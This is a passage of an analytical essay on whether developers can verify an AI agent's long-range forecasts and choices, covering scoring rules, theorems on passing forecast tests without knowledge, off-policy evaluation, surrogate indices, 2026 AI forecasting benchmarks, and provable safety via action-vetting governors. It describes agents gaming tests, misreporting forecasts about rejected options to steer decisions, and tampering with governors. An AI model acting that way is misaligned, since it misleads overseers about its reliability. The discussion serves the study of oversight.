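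Still, coherence alone seems an odd reason for an agent to be certain of finding the truth about a question that no finite record can answer. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2016) replies that coherence doesn't require this certainty if we give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the agent on the flooding river gives a credence of ½ to there being a last flood, but zero to its falling in any particular year. However long a dry spell lasts, the agent gives zero credence to the floods having stopped already, and before a last flood the river behaves just as it would if the floods never stopped. The agent's credence that the floods will stop for good therefore stays at ½ forever. The agent can foresee this, so it is certain that it will never find out. Elga argues that Bayesians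 who reject countable additivity can count even this extreme humility as rational. But the humble agent knows no more about the river than an agent whose credences are countably additive, and it can't learn from a long dry spell.

Others keep countable additivity but change something else. Brian Weatherson argues that modesty requires imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions. Each function may assign probability 1 to converging to the truth while the set as a whole never narrows. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* uses a theory of probability with infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. In this theory, an agent can give an appreciable probability to never finding the truth about questions that it expects finite evidence cannot settle.

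Whoever is right, this kind of certainty cannot help anyone decide whether to trust an agent, because under the standard rules every coherent agent has it, including the man who expects rain on odd-numbered days.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate also tends to overestimate that option's value, even when each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose that three options have the same true value, and that the agent's estimate of each contains an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. On average, it is too high by 3 / (2√π), or about 0.85.

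The problem gets worse as the agent considers more options:

| Number of equally good options | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 |

If the agent on the river considers a hundred plans that are all worth 50 units, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 units, it will expect about 75 units from the plan it picks. An agent that considers more plans may therefore overestimate the value of its choices by more without choosing any better.

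This may seem to conflict with Dawid's theorem. "Look only at the options the agent chose" is a rule that his theorem allows, since the agent chooses before it sees the results. A coherent agent is therefore certain that its forecasts for those options will be right on average. The explanation is that a coherent agent doesn't use raw estimates as its forecasts. It first combines them with its prior, which usually pulls them towards the middle. If the true values of similar projects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors follow one with standard deviation σ, then

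corrected estimate = m + w × (raw estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose m is 50, and τ and σ are both 10. Then w is ½, and a raw estimate of 60 for the dam becomes 55. Among all projects of this kind with a raw estimate of 60, the average true value is 55, even if we count only the ones the agent picked. With three equally good options, τ is zero, so every estimate shrinks to m and the excess disappears.

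The correction can also change which option ranks first. Suppose a lower dam has a raw estimate of 57, and σ is only 5 because engineers know the site well. Then w is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 55.6, slightly more than the full dam's 55.

However, the correction is only as good as the figures that go into it. The same raw estimate of 60 gives different answers if we change them (with τ still 10):

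| Average value of similar projects (m) | Standard deviation of errors (σ) | Corrected estimate for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 55 |
| 50 | 20 | 52 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 44 |

If the last row is correct and the agent uses the first, it will still expect 11 units too much from dams like this one. For yields over a decade, the agent can estimate how much they vary and how large its own errors are by comparing old forecasts with what old projects delivered. It would have to assume both figures for total consequences, because nobody has ever measured those.

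### Faults an agent can find in itself

An agent can still find many errors in its own reasoning. It can check whether its probabilities are coherent. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a flood in the next decade and 0.5 to no flood, it should be willing to pay 60 for a bet that returns 100 if there is a flood and 50 for a bet that returns 100 if there isn't. It would then pay 110 and get back 100 whatever happened. It can also recheck its arithmetic, check whether it has shrunk its estimates, and compare its short-run predictions with results. If 80 out of a hundred dams yielded less than its median forecast, that would be strong evidence of a mistake, though it wouldn't show what the mistake was.

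But most of these checks use the model that is in question. An agent whose model leaves out silt will get 60 for the dam every time it redoes the calculation, and its credences may still be coherent. An agent with a dogmatic prior may even predict the results of its own dams well and still be wrong about wetlands. Only the comparison with results can show that the model is wrong, and only about things that somebody has measured. A silt survey would expose the first agent's mistake, but that agent calculates that the survey is worth nothing, so it has no reason to pay for one.

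## Whether developers can test forecasts of consequences

Developers can pay for a check such as a silt survey even if the agent thinks it isn't worth making. They can also record the agent's predictions and compare them with what happens. This is fairly easy for next year's floods, harder for what an unrestored wetland would have yielded if it had been restored, and harder still for effects a century away.

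### Scoring forecasts that have come due

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For yes-or-no events, the best known is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a flood a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the river floods and 0.81 if it doesn't.

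A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose the agent believes that a flood has probability q but reports f. Its expected Brier score is

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = q × (1 − q) + (f − q)²

The reported forecast f affects only the last term, which is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise. If q is 0.7, an honest agent expects a score of 0.21, and one that claims to be certain of a flood expects 0.30.

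Some rules that look sensible aren't proper. If developers penalized an agent by the distance between its forecast f and the outcome x (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), an agent that gives the event a probability of q = 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × f = 0.7 − 0.4f. This is lowest when f is 1, so training on this rule would teach the agent to exaggerate.

The Brier score also separates the two forecasters who passed the basic calibration check when it rained every other day. The one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and the one who is always right scores 0.

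Developers can't decide whether to trust an agent just by checking that its average score is below a fixed pass mark, such as 0.2. If the events are like tosses of a fair coin, even someone who knows the exact probabilities will average 0.25 and fail. If the developers raise the pass mark to let this person through, anyone who always says 50 per cent will pass too, whatever the events are like.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

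This is a simple case of a general problem. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still become calibrated, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who chooses the weather:

1. The forecaster may announce only certain probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Her loss is her calibration error over a long, fixed number of days.
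2. Suppose she knew how Nature was choosing, though not the result of any random draw. She could work out the true probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest tenth and end up close to calibrated.
3. So she has a good reply to every strategy Nature could use, including every random one.
4. By the minimax theorem of game theory, she must then have a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. She can use it without knowing anything about Nature's choice.

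Oakes's adversary, who made every forecast wrong, had to know the forecast before setting the chance of rain. Here, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and all her past forecasts but can't know today's random draw in advance.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument beyond calibration to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of days. If someone who announces the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95 per cent of the time, then some random strategy passes it at least 95 per cent of the time on every possible sequence of weather. The proof is almost the same. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so by a minimax theorem she has a strategy that works without that knowledge.

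If a test must have at most a 5 per cent chance of failing a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, someone who always forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain is certain to pass any test of up to four days. If a fair coin decided the weather, that forecast would be correct, and each sequence of four days would have a probability of 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. A test that failed the forecast on even one sequence would therefore exceed the 5 per cent limit. In longer tests the same forecaster can fail, for instance if it rains on 80 days out of 100, and needs a more complicated random strategy.

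Keeping the test secret doesn't help much. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known tests. If each of those tests would pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, the mixture would too. Letting the test run indefinitely isn't enough either. The game theorist Eran Shmaya proved that, under a mild mathematical condition, ignorant forecasters can pass every test that compares predictions with outcomes.

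Checking calibration only on selected days, such as those after rain, doesn't help either. In work that Foster and Vohra describe, Sandroni, Vohra and Rann Smorodinsky showed that one strategy can eventually be calibrated on every selection of days that a computer program could make. Foster and Vohra add that this guarantee covers only past forecasts. At some distant date, those forecasts will agree with past weather, but the next forecast may still be poor.

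A good record is still some evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. The theorems show that an ignorant forecaster could pass a test, not that most forecasters who pass are ignorant. If a hydrologist with no interest in game theory passes a hard test, she probably knows something about rivers. Developers have more reason to worry about an agent they have trained on the test itself, because training favours whatever passes, whether or not the agent understands what it is forecasting.

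One way to test forecasts is to compare rival forecasters instead of judging one alone. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* and earlier work by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein take this approach. Suppose one forecaster announces the true probabilities. Let P be the probability her forecasts gave to the full sequence of outcomes, and Q the probability her rival's gave to it. The expected value of Q / P is at most 1, so the chance that Q ever reaches 20 times P is at most one in twenty, whatever the rival's strategy. If the true chance of rain is 80 per cent every day and the rival always says 50, P will typically be 20 times Q after little more than two weeks of daily forecasts. But a rival who copies her will tie with her, and if neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, the comparison shows only which of them did better.

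Another approach is to assume something about the events. Suppose developers know that every dam has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. They can then ask the forecaster to state that chance at the start, and count the forecast as a pass if it is within 0.05 of the share of the next thousand dams that fail. Someone who knows the chance will pass more than 99 per cent of the time, but no method of guessing can guarantee more than about a one in ten chance of passing. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) reaches a similar result from the weaker assumption that the order of events makes no difference to their probability. On that assumption, any strategy for forecasting without knowledge of the process fails for a set of processes that is large in the topological sense Belot used. But the result depends on assuming that later dams resemble earlier ones,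 which Hume said we could not prove.

Developers can also require the forecaster to give a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every history that might occur, including those that never do. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) shows that this makes it possible to construct a test that passes the true theory and that no random strategy can reliably beat. Sandroni's argument implies that such a test can have no fixed deadline, so developers can't count on a verdict by any particular date. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra instead limited how much the forecaster can compute. They described a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can beat only by solving problems thought to be too hard for any practical computer. Cheating might therefore be impractical, but only if developers use the right test.

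### Forecasts about options nobody took

All these tests require a known outcome, so developers can't use them on the agent's forecast for the wetland. The agent could have given any figure low enough to keep the dam ranked first, and its record would look the same.

An agent may gain by lying about the option it wants developers to reject. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Experts take turns revising a public forecast, and each is paid according to how much her revision improves the forecast's score. The company then invests in whichever project looks more likely to make a profit and cancels all payments for forecasts about the other.

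| | Current public forecast of a profit | What the last expert believes |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the expert says what she believes, the company chooses wind. She hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so she earns nothing. If she instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. Her correction to the solar forecast then earns her 2/9 on average under a strictly proper rule. The company gets a one-in-three chance of a profit instead of two in five, and it never finds out that she lied about wind.

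Chen and colleagues prove that, in such a market, honest forecasts are always the best policy only if the company might choose any option, whatever the final forecast. To see why, suppose that after some forecast it would never choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then have exactly the same expected payment for every report they could make. Whatever report is best for one is best for the other, so it can't be the honest report for both. (With a single expert, there are exceptions, but they are rare.)

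Giving every option some chance of being chosen is also enough, if the company divides each payment by the probability of the option it chose. Suppose an agent's developers build the dam with probability 0.9 and restore the wetland with probability 0.1. They score the wetland forecast only if they restore the wetland, and then they multiply the score by 10. Since 0.1 × 10 = 1, the agent expects the same penalty for a bad wetland forecast as it would if they always scored it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

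The developers can make the less attractive option as unlikely as they like, but they must sometimes carry it out. If restoring the wetland is worth 10 units less than building the dam, a one-in-ten chance of restoring it loses one unit on average. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for honest forecasts. Taking the same chance would be reckless if the rejected option were to poison the river, yet developers most need to trust forecasts about options that harmful. If they reduced the chance to one in a million, they would have to multiply the score by a million whenever they carried out the option, and they would almost never learn whether the forecast was right.

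Chen and colleagues also consider asking an expert only to recommend an option and paying her more if it turns out well. The company can then always follow her advice, and if it wants to maximize expected value, the payment gives her an incentive to recommend the option she thinks will do so. However, this doesn't test whether her beliefs about the options are accurate.

### Longer plans and thinner evidence

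Developers sometimes use records from an older policy that chose partly at random to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation. A standard method keeps only the runs in which the old policy did what the new one would have done, and gives more weight to runs whose actions the old policy was less likely to choose.

This can work well for a single decision. But suppose a plan specifies whether to open or close a sluice gate at each of 20 steps, and the old policy chose by tossing a fair coin each time. The chance that a run follows the whole plan is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so developers would need about a hundred million runs to get a hundred that follow it.

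| Steps in the plan | Runs that follow it, if the old policy agrees half the time | Runs that follow it, if the old policy agrees 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 3 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 8 |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 194 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 38,000 |

The evidence stays useful for longer if the new plan closely resembles what the old policy usually did, but this helps developers least with unfamiliar plans.

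Developers can get more out of the same records by assuming that what happens next depends only on the river's current condition and the next action. They can then piece together a 20-step plan from parts of different runs, which may greatly reduce the amount of data they need. But this requires a description of the river's condition that leaves out nothing important. If the records include the water level but not the silt, two rivers with identical records may behave quite differently ten years later.

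A simulator lets developers start from the same situation as often as they like and observe the simulated outcome of every option they try. They can build a dam in one run and restore a wetland in the next, and they can test plans that would be too dangerous on a real river.

How much developers learn about the real river depends on how accurate the simulator is. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 30 units, the average of a million runs has a standard error of only 0.03. But if the programmers left out silt, as in the agent's first model, that average will be very close to 60, while the dam's expected value on the finer model is 48, and more runs won't correct the error. Developers can compare the simulator with the real river for completed projects, and a simulator that does well on many different projects deserves some trust. For a kind of project nobody has tried, developers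 have to assume that the simulator will still be accurate.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Even when someone carries out an option, the important results may come too late to be useful. Economists and technology companies often measure something early that predicts the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and two colleagues, combines many early measurements into a single prediction.

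Suppose researchers want to know how a training programme affects employment over ten years but have only 18 months of results. They first look at older records that cover people for the full ten years. In those records, people with a job at 18 months went on to work 70 per cent of the time, and those without one worked 30 per cent of the time. In the new experiment, 60 per cent of trainees and 50 per cent of the comparison group have a job at 18 months, a difference of 0.1. The predicted long-run effect of the programme is therefore 0.1 × (70 − 30) = 4 percentage points. The full method works the same way but uses many early measurements and facts about each person from before the programme.

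Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a randomised job-training experiment in California that already had nine years of employment records. Using only the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error about 35 per cent smaller. They compared the prediction with what happened, which is much better evidence than a plausible argument that early results should matter.

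*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made a similar comparison for a company's revenue. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. Early measurements therefore seem to need a good model of how they relate to later ones. Companies don't always use one. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the simplest surrogate used in industry is an "autosurrogate", which treats the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect on the same metric.

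*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

1. Nothing hidden influences both who receives the treatment and how they do, as when researchers assign it at random.
2. Once we know the early measurements and people's starting characteristics, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
3. Early measurements predict late outcomes in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment.

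A randomized experiment guarantees only the first of these. The second can fail even if the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through what researchers measured early. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden factor may affect both the early and late results. For example, people who love a website visit it often and remain customers for years. If the company uses irritating notifications to increase visits, it will predict from old records that customers will stay longer, but the notifications may drive them away. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the early measurement but worsens the late outcome.

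Judging a new dam's first ten years by the records of century-old dams relies on the same assumptions. If the new dam's effect on silt doesn't show up in those ten years, the second assumption fails. If the climate has changed since the old dams were built, the third may fail too. There are also no old records of total consequences.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Another approach is to check forecasts made long ago against what happened. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist.

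Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, had suitable forecasts because Philip Tetlock had collected them himself. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast border changes and secessions in 40 cases. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. These are the average Brier scores:

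| | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the actual rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The third row is a demanding comparison because it uses the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat it over 25 years, giving an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened within that time and 9 per cent to those that did not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that if we pick one change that happened and one that did not, the specialists gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 97 per cent of the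 time, compared with 89 per cent for other forecasters. On borders, being a specialist made no difference.

This is good evidence that useful 25-year forecasts are possible, but the study is small. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' success depends on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues also say that their questions were easy and the period was calm. They asked only what would happen, not how it would differ if some government chose another policy, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that anyone could compare options.

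The same participants also forecast nuclear war, and a single event could have reversed their ranking. The specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 5 per cent to a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 per cent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't tell whether the true risk was 5 per cent a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use is about 28 per cent, so such a period is only modest evidence against a risk that high.

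Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score when the main concern is a catastrophe. This score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who gave it 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent have similar Brier scores, 0.81 and about 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 6.9. The larger difference gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss small risks, but developers still can't identify those who dismissed one until a disaster happens. Tetlock and colleagues also recommend simulations, in which people can replay events more than once.

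### Checks that need no outcome

Developers can test some properties of a forecast for the year 2126 today. Daniel Paleka and colleagues compiled a set of such tests for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They ask a model several logically related questions and see whether its answers fit together. Writing F(P) for the probability it gives to a statement P, four of the checks are:

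| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |

Developers can find some errors in a model's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. For example, a dam that fails by 2050 has also failed by 2100, so if a model gives a 20 per cent chance of failure by 2050 and a 15 per cent chance by 2100, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. Developers can run this check without building the dam, so it also works on forecasts about options they will never choose.

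But a model can easily pass these four checks with uninformative forecasts, for example by answering 50 per cent to every question. That model would fail a check that F(P) × F(Q given P) equals F(P and Q), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A more sophisticated model could pass every check with forecasts that are just as uninformative, like those of Kadane's man, who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day. Consistency checks help developers reject forecasts, even where no other test is available, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy.

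Some checks also require an assumption about the world. If a forecaster gives nuclear war a 1 per cent chance each year and treats the years as independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Someone who answers 10 per cent for the century is inconsistent, unless they expect the risk to fall soon. Tetlock and colleagues found that people's 10- and 25-year forecasts were closer to this formula than to simple addition, although most of those who started with a risk above zero raised it too slowly as the forecast period lengthened.

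### How AI forecasters stand in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best people, at least over a few months. One of the main tests is ForecastBench, which asks for probabilities of future events and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems match them. A test for a difference in accuracy between the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with no difference.

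The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026.

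A different objection is that some ForecastBench questions give forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and this price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because the best of so many scores will look good partly by luck, as with the optimizer's curse. If this is right, a program that copied the market price would rank very highly, just as the rival ties with an expert by repeating her forecasts.

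Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems more fairly by having them answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time one had done so, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

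These results are impressive but cover short periods. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and the questions in the Metaculus Cup all had answers by September. Most such questions are also about what will happen, not what would follow from each of several options. Developers might try to get a longer record quickly by having a model forecast past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers often leaks into such tests.

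The record for people is a little longer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of their questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Three years of results therefore give no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for the rest of the century. AI systems already make long-range forecasts too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one about a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold and got a forecast that runs to 2040, which nobody can score yet.

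## Whether developers can prove that an agent chooses well

If developers could prove from an agent's program that it will choose well, they would not have to wait until 2040 to judge it. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones that nobody will ever observe.

Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 units of water. At most 20 units flow in each day, and the gate can release up to 25. Every morning, before the day's water arrives, an agent releases enough to bring the level to 80 or lower. If the reservoir starts the morning with at most 100 units, the gate can release the 20 units or fewer needed, and the day's inflow then raises the level to at most 100. The same is therefore true every morning after that, so the reservoir never overflows.

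This proof holds for any length of time. But it assumes that the inflow never exceeds 20 units, which is a claim about the river rather than the program. It also doesn't show that the agent chose well, because farmers downstream might have made better use of the water if the agent had kept more for August.

### Checking every agent automatically

Jilk examines whether developers could automate proofs that an agent chooses well. He describes an agent's life as a history of alternating actions and observations, and a rule as a set of acceptable histories. He considers rules that permit some histories but not all, and that always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent always obeys such a rule.

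His proof uses Rice's theorem, published in 1953 by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop.

Suppose a rule forbids an agent that manages a reservoir from opening the gate fully, because that would flood a road. For any program M, developers could build an agent that runs one more step of M each day and opens the gate fully if M stops, and never otherwise. This agent obeys the rule forever if and only if M never stops. A procedure that could check every agent could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Developers could simulate the agent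 and would eventually catch it breaking the rule if M stops, but if M never stops, the simulation would run forever without confirming that the agent obeys the rule.

We can easily prove that many programs never stop, though, such as one that only counts upwards. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all agents, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent. Developers can also design an agent with a proof in mind, like the one at the reservoir.

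Jilk accepts this, and notes that it is easy to prove an agent obeys the rules if it never acts. But he expects the proof to be hard for anything more capable. Developers would need a new proof whenever they changed the code, and if the agent learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn from. Engineers prove things about microprocessor designs, but they have built microprocessors before and know what each part should do. Jilk thinks the specification for a general intelligence would keep changing as people worked out how to build one.

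### A component that vets each action

Jilk suggests instead placing a small component, which he calls a deontological governor, between the agent and its controls, so that developers don't have to prove anything about the agent itself. The governor checks each action the agent proposes against a rule and replaces any action that breaks it. Developers need to prove only once that the governor works, even if the agent keeps learning, though they would have to update the rule if they changed the agent's sensors or controls.

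In the example, a governor would refuse to open the gate fully whether or not M stops. Developers still couldn't predict what the agent would try to do, but they would no longer need to. For rules about actions, this removes much of the difficulty that Rice's theorem creates.

Some rules are harder to enforce this way. If the agent can write other programs, the rule must also forbid writing any program that would break it. The governor then has to check whether each new program would break the rule, which is the original problem. Developers could require every new program to use the same governor, but this would limit what the agent could create. They also have to stop the agent from tampering with the governor.

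A bigger problem is finding the right rule. We care about an agent's actions because of how they affect people. Jilk argues that to find rules that guarantee good outcomes, we would have to work backwards from outcomes to actions, which requires a complete model of the world. Physicists can make only limited predictions even for three bodies that attract one another, and our models of how people will react are much worse. He concludes that nobody can guarantee that an agent's actions will have only good outcomes.

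We can prove some outcomes without a complete model. The reservoir proof relies on a single fact about the river and holds for any weather or politics consistent with that fact. Jilk's argument is much stronger against a guarantee of good outcomes in general, because no short list of facts determines all of a dam's consequences.

Developers can make a proof easier by applying it only to some inner part of the agent, but they then prove less. Jilk imagines a component that outputs only "good" or "bad", meant to indicate whether the agent's next choice of action will be good or bad. A developer can easily write this component so that it always outputs "good", and prove that it does. The agent then has provably good intentions, but the rest of the program still determines how the agent acts.

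Serious designs can have the same gap. A decision-making layer might provably obey the instruction "never kill a human", but somebody has to define killing for it, and a list of ways to kill will always be incomplete. If the instruction is not to cause anyone's death, whether the agent has obeyed depends on what counts as a cause. It is far from clear, for example, whether building a dam that slightly raises the risk of a war would break the instruction.

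### Agents that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the broader claim that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only if the system has stopped changing what it does. His central theorem, which concerns programs that rewrite themselves, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewriting will change whether it is safe. He acknowledges that this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe or staying unsafe, instead of to safety itself. The theorem also assumes that the rewriting makes at least one safe program unsafe.

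Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows how little the theorem adds. A program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each rewriting leaves it able to answer at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next rewriting, and anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict this without any calculation. Only whether the program is safe now is undecidable, and we already knew that from Rice's theorem. Yet Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after the next change, which is false in his example.

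Developers can also sometimes certify a system that keeps changing. Suppose the reservoir agent rewrites its forecasting code every night, and so keeps changing how far below 80 units it lowers the water, but never alters the instruction to bring the level down to 80 or lower. The proof that the reservoir never overflows still holds, even if the agent goes on behaving in new ways forever.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a program can pass any test that uses a finite number of inputs by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This limits what testing can show, but it doesn't apply to a proof that works from the program's code. He argues further that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and so needs a supervisor of its own. Jilk's governor is a counterexample when the rules concern actions, because it only has to recognise a forbidden action when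 the agent proposes one.

He concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether any given fixed, finite system is safe, though the search might take too long to be practical. He also accepts that his theorem may not apply if developers restrict how a system can change itself. Given these concessions, the paper adds little to the reasons for pessimism that Jilk had already given developers.

### Proving that a plan is best

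To prove that a choice is optimal, developers must compare it with every alternative, which they can do in a small enough model. They don't need to make this comparison to prove that an agent obeys a rule.

Suppose a dam is either clear or silted at the start of each decade, and the agent can see which. Running the dam yields 6 units in a decade that starts clear and 2 in one that starts silted. A clear dam that runs for a decade has a 0.4 chance of being silted at the end of it. A silted dam stays silted until the agent spends a decade flushing it, which yields nothing but leaves it clear. The discount factor is 0.5 per decade. The agent's plan is to run the dam when it is clear and flush it when it is silted. If C and S are the values of starting with a clear dam and a silted one, then

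C = 6 + 0.5 × (0.6C + 0.4S)

S = 0 + 0.5 × C

so C = 10 and S = 5. Now suppose the agent departs from the plan once and then returns to it. Running a silted dam for a decade is worth 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than 5. Flushing a clear dam is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 10.

These two comparisons prove that no other plan does better than this one, even one that departs from it thousands of times. If a plan departs a finite number of times, we never lose anything by cancelling its last departure, then the one before that, and so on until we reach the original plan. If it departs forever, we can ignore everything after some distant decade, because discounting makes later outcomes nearly worthless. This argument is standard in dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. But it proves only that the plan is optimal in expectation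 under this model's probabilities, and the model may leave out relevant parts of the real world.

Larger models can make the comparison very expensive. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If the tastes of the ingredients simply added up, you could make the best salad by walking along the bar once and taking everything you like. But you might love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and find them disgusting together, so you have to consider combinations. With 30 ingredients, there are 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, or about a billion, and imagining one per second would take 34 years. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives the last figure as 37 billion years, apparently by mistake.)

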